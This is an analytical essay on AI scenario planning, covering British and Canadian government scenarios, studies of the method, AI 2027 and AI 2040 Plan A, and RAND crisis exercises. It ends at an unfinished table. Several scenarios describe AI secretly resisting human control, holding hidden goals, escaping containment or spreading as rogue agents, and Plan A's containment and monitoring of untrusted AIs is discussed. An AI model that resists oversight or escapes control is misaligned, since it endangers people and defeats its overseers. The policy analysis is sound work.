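- **Augmented Growth:** AI can do most of the tasks of a remote worker, but people still supervise it and unemployment stays stable. After dangerous accidents, the European Union, Britain's intelligence partners and other allies agree on safety standards. Compliance elsewhere is only partial and hard to confirm.
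- **Transformation Economy:** AI is as capable as in Augmented Growth, but companies use it to replace workers. Two American companies dominate, and a country's access to the best systems may depend on its political alignment.
- **Take-Off:** From 2029, AI outperforms experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The United States and China are in an arms race as tense as the cold war, both neglect safety, and the leading system secretly resists human control.

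Even the highest score for cooperation represents much less than the treaties and joint projects that researchers have proposed. At that score, rivals still compete and build military AI. None of the five futures includes a pause or binding limits agreed by the United States and China, so officials can use the set to study how Britain would cope without such an agreement, but not with one.

The strongest AI also appears only alongside the worst security and the least cooperation. If a policy fails in Take-Off, officials cannot easily tell whether the AI's abilities, the arms race or the loss of control caused the failure. The office notes that very capable AI could either drive an arms race or push countries to cooperate, so a sixth scenario with strong AI and strong cooperation would have been reasonable.

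Progress could be faster than Take-Off describes. In that scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2029, but the AI Futures Project's forecasters think it could well come before 2028.

### No odds and no British policy

The office does not estimate how likely each scenario is. Departments can therefore start work without agreeing on the odds, and they have less excuse to prepare only for the future they expect. But the Treasury cannot use the scenarios to decide how much to spend preparing for each one. Some of the office's general findings are close to forecasts, however. For example, it expects a few companies to keep dominating frontier AI, which implies that the Open Frontier scenario, in which many companies and countries compete, is unlikely.

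The stories also leave out any response by the British government, so that departments can add their own policies and compare the results. This makes the futures bleaker than they might be if Britain acted. Foreign governments do act in the stories. In Take-Off, for example, the leading American companies merge into a partnership with the US government.

The health department has already adapted the scenarios. It assumed that AI would be highly capable, kept only the three scenarios in which that is true, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI specialists about what each would mean for patients and staff. This is a sensible way to find out where the health service might fail, but it cannot show whether a plan would waste money if progress slowed, because the department dropped both scenarios in which that happens.

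### How the earlier set aged

The Government Office for Science did not release its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) to the public until April 2025, more than a year after the date on the cover. AI was changing quickly in the meantime. By METR's measure, the longest software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time grew from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

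In an annex to the new set, the office explains what it changed.

| Earlier scenario | Closest new scenario | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | AI is useful even if progress slows. Adoption falls from 2 to 1, now the lowest plausible level. |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1, because this future now represents a slowdown. |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5, because widespread job losses require widespread use. |
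| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1 and cooperation from 2 to 1. |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off, which absorbs its themes | Augmented Growth takes its place, to balance risks with opportunities. |

The office rewrote all of the scenarios within three years but changed its list of uncertainties much less. Events explain only some of the changes. The combination of mass job losses and moderate AI adoption, for example, was odd from the start, yet it had passed both the coherence test and the experts' vote.

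The new scenarios may become outdated just as quickly. In Slow Burn, AI still struggles to produce novel insights in 2030, but general-purpose models had already made advances in mathematics by late 2026.

### One policy in five futures

Suppose the British government rents a leading American model to run its tax and benefits services and builds no alternative. In the table below, the middle column applies the office's scenarios to this policy, and the last column adds a judgement about what would have helped.

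| Future | How the policy fares | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | It works well. Competition keeps prices low, although a market crash in 2028 ruins many start-ups. | A large supplier and a short contract |
| Open Frontier | Britain overpays, because open-weight models are nearly as good. Many of those are Chinese, and users can easily remove their safeguards. | Software that works with several models, and Britain's own security tests |
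| Augmented Growth | It mostly works, but compute is scarce and staff who depend on AI struggle when it fails. | Reserved computing capacity, and staff who can work without AI |
| Transformation Economy | The model does the job, but the profits go abroad and Britain has little bargaining power. Open-weight models are about 18 months behind. | A tested replacement, and joint bargaining with other countries |
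| Take-Off | Britain gets limited access to the leading system months after the American government does. The system has hidden goals, so relying on it is dangerous. | Strict limits on what AI may do unsupervised, and offices that can run without it |

The ability to switch models and to work without AI would help in most of these futures and do little harm in the others, so both are good candidates for no-regrets actions, which are measures worth taking under every future considered plausible. Paying for earlier access to the newest American model is riskier. It would be valuable in Transformation Economy, but in Take-Off it would bring the dangerous system into government sooner. A forecast that AI will be much more capable by 2030 would not reveal this problem, because it does not cover who will control the AI or whether it will obey them.

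The exercise also suggests a warning sign, which is a widening gap between open-weight models and the frontier. If the gap grew from about three months towards the 18 months in Transformation Economy, Britain's fallback would be weakening, and ministers would have a reason to pay for a British or shared alternative. They could agree now on the gap that would trigger this spending, for example nine months.

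### The Canadian exercise

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa to discuss what AI might mean for national security. The Centre for International Governance Innovation ran the day with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The organisers combined three uncertainties, according to Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*. Five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three patterns of competition between developers give 30 possible futures, from which they picked five for 2030:

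- **AI Stall:** AI is barely better than in 2026, but it is more reliable and in use almost everywhere.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI is just short of AGI, and experts cannot tell whether it is about to level off or leap ahead.
- **Hypercompetition:** Two or more companies or governments each control a superintelligence.
- **Hyperpower:** A single company or government controls the only superintelligence.
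- **Rogue ASI:** Nobody can control the superintelligence that people have built.

Superintelligence appears in three of these five futures but in only one of the British ones. The Canadian organisers deliberately favoured extreme futures that governments tend to neglect, so the two groups did not necessarily disagree about how likely superintelligence is. The Canadians consider it highly unlikely that people would control a superintelligence, but they included two futures in which people do because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

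Unlike the British office, Cass-Beggs and da Mota attach policy responses to each future. Their main recommendation is that governments start preparing now for AGI or superintelligence within five years. In their view, even a 5 percent chance would make it irresponsible to have no plan. Other recommendations from the workshop include:

- Prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the global risk tolerable.
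- Negotiate arms control for military AI, and consider agreed rules for sabotage and retaliation so that a crisis does not escalate by accident.
- Build safeguards against one leader, company or country taking control of powerful AI.
- Promote reliable AI, but limit its use in areas such as nuclear launch decisions.

If the leading AI powers refuse to cooperate, other governments should prepare agreements that those powers could join later. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also suggest emergency plans in case a superintelligence goes rogue. These could include shutting down the internet, with offline backups to keep society running. Such backups would also help the British tax office in the example above.

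The workshop gives these ideas less independent support than it might seem to, because the organisers chose the futures and sent participants a background paper on them in advance. Cass-Beggs had already proposed, in the 2024 framework convention, that states ban AI that posed an intolerable global risk. The participants spent the day on three kinds of superintelligence, so they were likely to ask for international controls. If they had spent it on AI Stall, they would probably have talked more about retraining and cyber defence.

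### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

or 33 percent. With ten such steps, it is 11 percent.

A scenario cannot be more likely than any one of the events in it, but readers often judge it to be, because each detail helps to explain the next. This mistake is called the conjunction error. In Open Frontier, conflict disrupts the supply of chips, AI progress slows, open-weight models catch up, the leading companies lose value, and Chinese systems become the standard in most of the world. That sequence is less likely than a slowdown in AI progress, which occurs in every future where all five things happen and also in many where the other four do not.

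In *Multiple scenario development* (1993), the business scholar Paul Schoemaker suggested that scenarios work partly by exploiting this error to counteract overconfidence. For example, an official who is sure that AI will keep improving reads a convincing story about a slowdown and becomes less sure. This helps if the official was overconfident, but it would also be a mistake for the official to take the story's vividness as evidence that a slowdown is coming.

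### Does the method improve judgement?

Scenario planning owes much of its reputation to the oil company Shell, which adopted it in the late 1960s and coped well when oil prices jumped in 1973. By 1981, 38 percent of America's thousand largest companies reported using it, according to Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. Because hundreds of companies used the method, one famous success is weak evidence that it works. Phadnis and colleagues found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all conducted with students.

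Two of those experiments tested confidence and had opposite results. Schoemaker asked business students to estimate quantities such as profit margins and market share, with a range around each estimate. The students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, so they had become less confident. But there was no control group, and they might have widened their ranges on a second attempt anyway. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), who did use a control group, asked psychology students to forecast quantities like world population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Students who had read scenarios were more confident than those who had not.

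Simpler exercises have also had mixed results. Newby-Clark, Ross and Buehler describe one in which people made an optimistic or pessimistic prediction before estimating when they would finish a task. This did not make their estimates more accurate. In another, people who listed reasons for and against their answer became less overconfident.

The third student experiment was more favourable to scenario planning. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) tested 252 graduate management students and found that the method reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated their own decisions, so they may simply have felt better about them.

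The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a serious drawback when he tested the method on political experts for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He had them imagine many ways in which Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop (Econlib, 2006). Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were prone to confusion and gave competing outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent, according to CXO Advisory's summary of the book. For example, an expert might give Canada a 40 percent chance of breaking up and a 75 percent chance of staying together. Each new scenario made its outcome seem more likely, but the experts did not lower the probabilities of the other outcomes to match.

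Phadnis and colleagues tested working professionals on real decisions. At three American transport agencies, executives, planners and other specialists judged possible investments in roads, ports and railways over a 30-year horizon. They answered a questionnaire before a workshop, again after spending a morning on one scenario, and again after hearing about all the scenarios.

Between the first questionnaire and the last, experts changed 55 percent of 343 judgements at a state transport department and 69 percent of 285 at an ocean port. Their overall confidence did not change. At the port, it averaged 81 percent both before and after.

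The single scenario that each expert studied in the morning had a more predictable effect. When the group working on a scenario found an investment useful in that future, 63 percent of the judgements that changed became more favourable to it. When the group found it wasteful, 69 percent became less favourable. Experts changed about 36 percent of the judgements they had been completely sure of, compared with more than 70 percent of the rest.

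In the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose between committing money to specific projects and more flexible ways of investing. The share of answers favouring the least flexible option fell from 65 to 50 percent after the experts saw several scenarios.

None of the three workshops had a control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have changed as many minds. The 351 pairs of answers in the third workshop came from only 27 people, so the result is less certain than it would be with 351 independent pairs. Above all, nobody can yet say whether the new judgements were better, because the investments are meant to last for decades.

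Even so, the results matter for how governments use AI scenarios. A minister who reads a single vivid scenario, such as AI 2027, will probably favour policies that suit that future. Reading several is safer, and may also make flexible policies, such as short contracts for foreign models, more attractive.

Newer studies are somewhat more encouraging. *Overcoming strategic persistence* reports that scenario analysis helped players in a business game abandon a strategy that had stopped working. But the game rewarded switching, and a real government may not know whether its old strategy has failed.

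Forecasting tournaments can measure accuracy directly, because their questions resolve within a reasonable time. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analysed four years of tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies and found that less than an hour of training made forecasts 6 to 11 percent more accurate than those of an untrained group. According to Collins's *Better forecasting*, some of the forecasters learned to develop scenarios and others learned probabilistic reasoning. The scenario training included checking that the probabilities of all the options added up to 100 percent, which those given by Tetlock's experts had not. The overall gain cannot be credited to scenario training alone, but it suggests that planners should learn some probability before they write scenarios.

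### Using scenarios with forecasts

Scenarios are most useful for exposing assumptions that planners did not know they were making. For instance, the plan to rent an American model assumes that the US government will keep allowing Britain to use it. Scenarios also let officials compare policies under the same conditions and decide in advance what evidence would change their minds.

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests two such signs. Governments should rethink plans that assume AGI is far off if AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or if it automates more than half of AI research. It compares planning for AGI with military planning, in which officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

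Odds have to come from forecasters. Officials could ask them for the chances that AI progress will slow, continue or accelerate by 2030, which should add up to 100 percent. Asking for the probability of Open Frontier makes little sense, because a story with that many details will almost certainly not come true exactly as written. Sarma and colleagues also recommend asking how the odds would change under different policies. A minister who hears only that an event has a 20 percent chance does not learn whether government action would change that chance.

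No set of scenarios can cover every future. The British office scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations, and it wrote up five of them. *Polyscene* (2026) presents a program that can explore many more, producing a scenario for every combination of events it can reach within a set budget. This could help with the tunnel vision that sometimes occurs in workshops, but the program can only combine the events it has been given, and officials would still have to choose which scenarios to read.

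A policy that does well in every scenario may also fail in practice, because its success in the scenarios depends on what the planners imagined. In the British example, planners can easily write that the tax office switches to another model when the American one becomes unavailable. To find out whether it could, the government would have to turn the model off for a day and see whether people still got their benefits.

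## AI 2027 and AI 2040: a forecast and a recommendation written as stories

The AI Futures Project has written two scenarios that each follow a single future in detail. *AI 2027*, from April 2025, forecasts what will happen if AI companies keep racing. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, recommends what governments should do instead and tells the story of the years to 2040 as if governments had followed that advice. Thomas Larsen led the work on *Plan A*, and his five co-authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project.

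### How the forecast has held up

*AI 2027* is about 50 pages long and eventually moves month by month. Kokotajlo told the legal publication Lawfare in August 2026 that at each point its authors wrote down what they thought was most likely to happen next. The AI Futures Project says they drew on trends, wargames and expert comments. In the story, companies automate AI research in 2027, and the supplements to *AI 2027* put superintelligence in 2028. In one of the two endings, developers keep racing and lose control of a superintelligence, which kills everyone. In the other, they stop at a crucial moment and start again with AI they can control, but a small group gains lasting power over everyone else.

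So far the forecast has been more accurate about technology than about politics. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says that coding agents took over quickly in early 2026, much as the story describes. Its writer, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. By the project's own grading, measurable progress in 2025 was slower than in the story.

AI 2027's compute forecast looks roughly right up to the end of 2025. In it, the world's stock of computing power grows 2.25-fold a year and reaches the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. That growth rate implies about 20 million at the end of 2025, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate, and 44 million at the end of 2026.

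China has not followed the story in *AI 2027*, in which its leaders realize in mid-2026 that they are falling behind and begin to bring the country's AI research together under state control. Moonshot, Z.ai and others still release competing models. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes this as part of a pattern in which the project expects foreign leaders to adopt its own view of AI. The forecast's most important claims, about 2027 and 2028, are still unresolved.

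### The deal in AI 2040

*AI 2040* starts from a world in which superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. AI is the main issue in the 2028 American presidential election, and the candidates argue over five strategies, which Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

| Plan | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| A | Agree with China to slow down |
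| B | Sabotage rival projects to gain time |
| C | Use up its lead over China on safety work |
| D | Race to superintelligence |
| S | Seek a complete shutdown |

The winner chooses Plan A, and the story continues as follows.

| Date | Main events |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to declare their chips and stop training new models |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes under a limit on capability, which both countries raise together |
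| 2033 | Americans start to receive a "citizen's dividend" of $25,000 a year |
| Mid-2030s | Developers pause at AI as capable as the best human experts |
| 2036–37 | Only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs |
| 2040 | Governments hand some final powers to AI they trust, and superintelligence follows |

In the first step of the deal, the two governments order the few companies that make the chips to sell only to licensed customers. The governments also trace the chips already sold and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side can audit. Alexander says the monitoring devices would take one or two years to develop.

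Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba continue to compete, but they must publish how they train their models, a policy the authors call total research transparency. It lets outsiders spot dangerous methods and check what values a company is giving its AI. It also lets other companies and countries catch up, so that no single one dominates. The models stay private because users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. In this story, a secret project could also use a stolen or published expert-level model to build a superintelligence in only two months.

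During the long pause, millions to billions of expert-level AIs work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. People do not yet trust these AIs and keep them contained. Data connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, guards search visitors for storage devices, and AI from other companies and countries monitors for suspicious behaviour. Developers stop short of superintelligence because these measures would not contain it. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo said he doubted that a decade would be enough if people did the research without AI (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

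Life would still change faster than it ever has. The economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2035 the dividend reaches $1.6 million per person, adjusted for falling prices. Governments also have to limit growth, because small differences in growth rates between countries compound quickly. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase ninefold in ten years. Mowshowitz considers the growth figures optimistic but thinks the recommendations would still hold if growth were much slower.

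### Why China might agree

In the story, the United States has better models and far more chips in 2029, and automated research is about to widen its lead. China therefore gains from a deal that lets it catch up. Its leaders also share some American fears, including social disruption and loss of control.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that Beijing will see things this way. China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation, and its leaders may not believe that a gap of a few months in AI could be fatal. Kokotajlo replied that this would weaken the case for China to sign but strengthen the American one, because whoever is falling behind has more reason to want a deal. That is true, but for both sides to sign, each would have to believe it was behind or fear something worse than losing.

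The terms that attract China could also put off Washington. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A gives Chinese companies American algorithms and time to catch up. An American president would also have to defend to Congress a smaller American share of the world's computing power. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, gives the plan's figures, in which the American share falls from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent in 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 percent.

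### Why the plan has a time limit

AI 2040 argues against an indefinite halt because it predicts that any deal will eventually break down, as the START agreements and the Iran nuclear deal did. It recommends using the time before then to make AI safe. Better chips and algorithms will also let people build dangerous AI with less equipment, until inspectors can no longer find it all. Even a slow secret project might eventually succeed.

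Alexander adds that delay has a downside, because as the danger from AI falls, other dangers that AI might help reduce, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, become relatively more important. None of these arguments points to a particular year, and Kokotajlo says the pause could continue if alignment remained unsolved.

*AI 2040* says a government should prefer Plan S if it thinks a deal would last and that more capable AI would add more danger than help. But *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes it as saying that even a well-run shutdown could plausibly collapse within about a decade.

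### If someone cheats

According to Alexander, the authors estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The rest would be 300,000 H100s out of today's 20 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expected researchers to lose track of roughly a million chips, or 5 percent. But they relied on public information, while the governments in the story can demand customer records.

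If one secret project held all of the missing 1.5 percent of chips, the declared projects would still have about 65 times as many. AI 2040 calculates that the secret project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. Gan's model of a pause allows only months to respond, but it assumes that a cheating country can use all its chips. Plan A is meant to leave such a country only its hidden chips.

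*AI 2040* tests this with a Chinese project hidden under a hydroelectric dam, and overwhelmingly expects such a project to fail if inspections work as planned. It adds that the companies racing today are already, in effect, running several secret AGI projects. The forecast is weakest in assuming that inspections work. A secret project would also benefit from every method that honest companies published, and if it had 5 percent of the chips instead of 1.5 percent, the estimate of more than a decade would no longer apply.

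### The authors' own odds

Individual authors gave Plan A only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, according to Friedman. They also put the chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent. If that second figure assumes that governments have adopted the plan, the chance that they adopt it and keep it in good order for ten years is between

0.03 × 0.52 ≈ 0.016 and 0.15 × 0.52 ≈ 0.078

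or roughly 2 to 8 percent. In late July the authors put the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5 to 20 percent, Rodriguez and Cox report. That target is looser, so the higher range does not by itself show that they had become more hopeful. Kokotajlo also sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A.

Governments can change the odds of adoption by acting, so low odds are not a reason to reject a recommendation. The 48 percent figure matters more, because a collapse could leave the world worse off than if nobody had signed.

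### What a collapse would look like

Davidson compares Plan A to a city that halts a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry wood. Software stays close to its 2030 level, but the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. AI 2040 estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030 would therefore last about 15 days in 2033 (25 times as fast) and 14 hours in 2040 (625 times as fast).

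AI 2040 proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival's forces can reach them. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending an encrypted signal. If the deal breaks down, each side loses its new chips and the race restarts from roughly where it stood before.

Davidson explains why the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. Nuclear peace depends on neither side wanting to fire, whereas Plan A depends on each side being willing to fire even though it would lose its own data centres in return. If the United States cheated, China could destroy both countries' data centres or keep its own and race. Destroying them would also put China further behind, because each country would be left with the older chips it had in storage, and the United States would have ten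 times as many. Before any destruction, the United States would have less than twice as many chips as China in 2040. New factories and robots would also have to be destroyed, since they could quickly replace the chips, so most of the economy would be at stake.

Larsen accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if secret projects are a serious danger and both verification and mutual destruction are reliable. Davidson leans towards the opposite order, in which governments stop hardware growth first and let software improve slowly. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that improving it may produce AI whose reasoning people cannot read. But if that approach disappoints, governments can add data centres later, whereas persuading them to demolish data centres their economies depend on would be much harder. Given the authors'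 own estimate of how often the deal would fail, this is a strong reason to start with Davidson's version.

### Who decides what is too dangerous

In the story, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job in 2031. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and shout until China agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

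*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is not a procedure. Treaties usually narrow disputes by setting rules for them, as the World Trade Organization does for trade. Without such rules, governments would be putting their economies at a rival's mercy, with no intermediate steps between a disagreement and mutual destruction. Kokotajlo answered that the team had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better design, and still considered openness with case-by-case bargaining better than the present situation. He may be right that it would be an improvement, but governments would probably want to know the rules before signing.

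Even good rules would depend on people's judgment. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but the evidence that an AI project has become dangerous might be the opinion of experts who disagree with each other. An official who sees an unexplained rise in a data centre's power use has to decide whether it is an accounting error or a violation, and one who wants the programme to succeed may explain it away. The authors are most worried about a related failure, in which a harmful AI design gets past every safeguard. Open research helps because it lets more people raise the alarm, but a president could still ignore the warning.

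### Is the political will realistic?

Friedman argues that AI 2040 assumes away the hardest part of its plan. In the story, the American president rapidly takes charge of private companies and data centres, even though Congress, the courts and the states all have a say. The Chinese government opens itself to auditors, despite the fact that secrecy helps the Communist Party stay in power. Both do so in about three years, but according to the project's own assessment, much of the core work on verification has not started or is behind schedule. Canada and Mongolia also agree to host vulnerable foreign data centres, and a commentator quoted by Mowshowitz doubts that Canadian voters would accept them.

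Mowshowitz replies that crises change what is possible. At the start of 2020, few people would have predicted lockdowns lasting months or trillions of dollars in cash payments. But governments could lock down their own countries without a rival's consent, and a pandemic is much easier to recognize than an approaching superintelligence.

In the story, little of importance happens until the deal with China. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match its rules, partly because Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress.

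A more urgent problem is that Plan A may start too late. It begins under the president who takes office in January 2029. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo's median date in July for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. By November, in their *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland and colleagues thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. If either date is right, the current administration would have to negotiate the deal, and the devices for monitoring it do not yet exist.

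### Surveillance

Inspectors who can check every large data centre could also read what people ask AI. *Is it Actually a Deal?* lists the proposed worldwide limits on computing power: 100,000 H100s for services that promise to keep no record of customers' requests; 100 million for services with a weaker, probabilistic promise; and 100 billion for services with no such promise. At those limits, only one-millionth of the computing power would be covered by the full promise. The plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, so people could not avoid monitoring by running one themselves.

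Kokotajlo says the plan would still work with much more private use and without the ban on open models. He also argues that every alternative except a shutdown would be worse for privacy, because fewer companies and countries would control the best AI and the public would know less about it. This is a reasonable defence of openness in research, but that openness does not protect customers from a government that keeps the monitoring equipment and drops the privacy rules. The plan has no penalty for a government that does this.

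### Destroying the means of making chips

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed that governments with enough resolve for Plan A should dismantle the chip industry instead. They would destroy many existing chips, along with the factories and their equipment, and disperse the engineers. The reader argued that if the deal later failed, rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to negotiate another, and that officials could control factories more easily than ideas.

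The project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. It worried mainly that 100,000 hidden chips, which would give a country little advantage in a world full of data centres, might give it a decisive one in a world without them. The reader answered that chips wear out after about five years and that a country without advanced factories or robots would struggle to turn clever AI into power. Another reply was that people would waste much of the delay if they had no capable AI to help with alignment. The choice depends mainly on whether the world would be better prepared after decades without advanced AI, and neither side has much evidence on this.

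### What the story reveals and what it hides

Kokotajlo calls his method "scenario scrutiny". A planner writes out how a proposal would work in practice, because many plans fail when someone follows them step by step. The dispute of 2031 shows the benefit. If the authors had written only that regulators would agree on common standards, readers might not have noticed that nobody could settle a disagreement. Likewise, writing out a harmless-sounding promise to make progress "reversible" means saying which country would host the data centres and who would blow them up.

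The method is much weaker as a test of whether a plan would succeed. The authors deliberately make the American government wise and try to make China act in its own interest, but they also decide what China sees as its interest. Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, calls the result "selective optimism", because readers struggle to tell which events are forecasts and which are hopes. Larsen pointed him to a supplement that sorts them, but few readers of the story will consult it.

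A different author can use the same rules to reach a different ending. In a short story by the reader who wanted to dismantle the chip industry, an Indian company publishes a vague account of a new training method. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worry about fish near an ocean data centre. By the time tests suggest that the method makes AI more deceptive, companies elsewhere have copied it and the president is busy with a war. The treaty has not slowed anyone down much, although nobody has openly broken it.

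Both stories are fictional, so neither shows how regulators would really behave. But a government could use them to design an exercise that tests how fast its officials can recognize a dangerous method and get a decision from their leaders. Different people would have to play Washington, Beijing and the companies, and none of them could know the ending in advance.

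## Crisis exercises with officials and experts

In a crisis exercise, also called a tabletop exercise or wargame, participants play decision-makers who face a fictional emergency and have to agree on a response. Unlike readers of a written scenario, they must decide what to do without knowing how the story ends, and colleagues with other responsibilities can object to their choices.

RAND's "Day After AGI" series is the main example of crisis exercises on AGI. RAND used the "Day After" method to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to attacks on computer networks in the 1990s. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how senior officials and people from the telecommunications industry worked through an imaginary conflict with Iran six times in five months. In December 2024, RAND and Sunnylands, a conference centre in California, held a retreat that included a crisis exercise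 on AI for security officials and technology executives. By autumn 2025, RAND had run nine AGI scenarios a total of 52 times, according to Girven, a member of the team. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

### Two hours in the Situation Room

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. In most of the published exercises on national security, they play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. Someone playing the treasury secretary, for example, defends the Treasury's interests but does not have to imitate the person who holds the job. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the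 future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present.

In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence and public reports about the crisis. The players ask questions, discuss options that their fictional staff have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players respond again. They then look back at their first recommendations. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done to prevent the crisis.

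Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND's analysts compare the notes from several runs. The analysts look for the judgements that the players' advice depended on, the capabilities the players wished they had, and the plans the players thought should already exist. Girven says the aim is to improve preparedness rather than to make predictions.

RAND writes both turns in advance, so the second crisis happens regardless of what the players recommend in the first, and they don't find out whether their response would have worked.

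### Two Moonshots

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report on six runs of an exercise about a race with China. The exercise begins with American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Players had to judge whether the deadline was credible and what was holding American developers back. They often recommended more investment and looser energy rules. They also discussed giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

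In the second turn, a leading American company asks for direct government support because its AI has crossed a performance threshold that the company says amounts to AGI. The company has an obvious interest in being believed, so players wanted the government to be able to check such claims and to assess quickly how long the advantage from AGI would last. A quick assessment may be unrealistic, since METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic took eleven weeks and was still uncertain.

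The players' advice depended on which danger they feared most. Those more worried about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American development or hindering China's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage in return for an understanding with China.

The players' advice also depended on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting lead. Those who did wanted a more forceful response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. This belief also affected how seriously players considered measures that would help American AI but destabilize relations with China.

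Players disagreed partly about what AGI means, and their estimates of how much time they had depended on their definitions. Someone might expect to have years to adapt if they imagine AGI as a very capable office worker, but only weeks if they imagine a system that rapidly improves itself.

### A cyberattack with no known author

The Robot Insurgency exercise begins with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

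In all four runs, players found they could not choose a response without knowing who or what was behind the attack. They considered an attack by China an act of war, which might call for moving forces to deter China from acting in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI was acting on its own, the United States would need China's help immediately to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. Players thought it would be very difficult to mobilize against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

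A week later in the story, investigators confirm that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. Many players thought an effective response might be almost impossible by then.

They did find some measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They also wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines. But they did not know whether the government could do this, since it would need to know which systems were in use and get help at short notice from the companies that ran them.

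### A pandemic and mass unemployment

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set of exercises, with ten runs and 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only increased it. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them. Restricting models could hold back useful science, but watching those people works only if the authorities know who they are.

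Two further scenarios, Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society, extend the series beyond national security. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 runs between April 2025 and May 2026, with players from government, business and civil society. In nearly every run, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly. The games were about severe economic disruption from the start, so these warnings do not help settle economists' disagreement over how likely it is. They do suggest that people from different professions doubt that existing support for the unemployed would be enough.

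| Scenario | Runs | Participants | What players thought the country needed |
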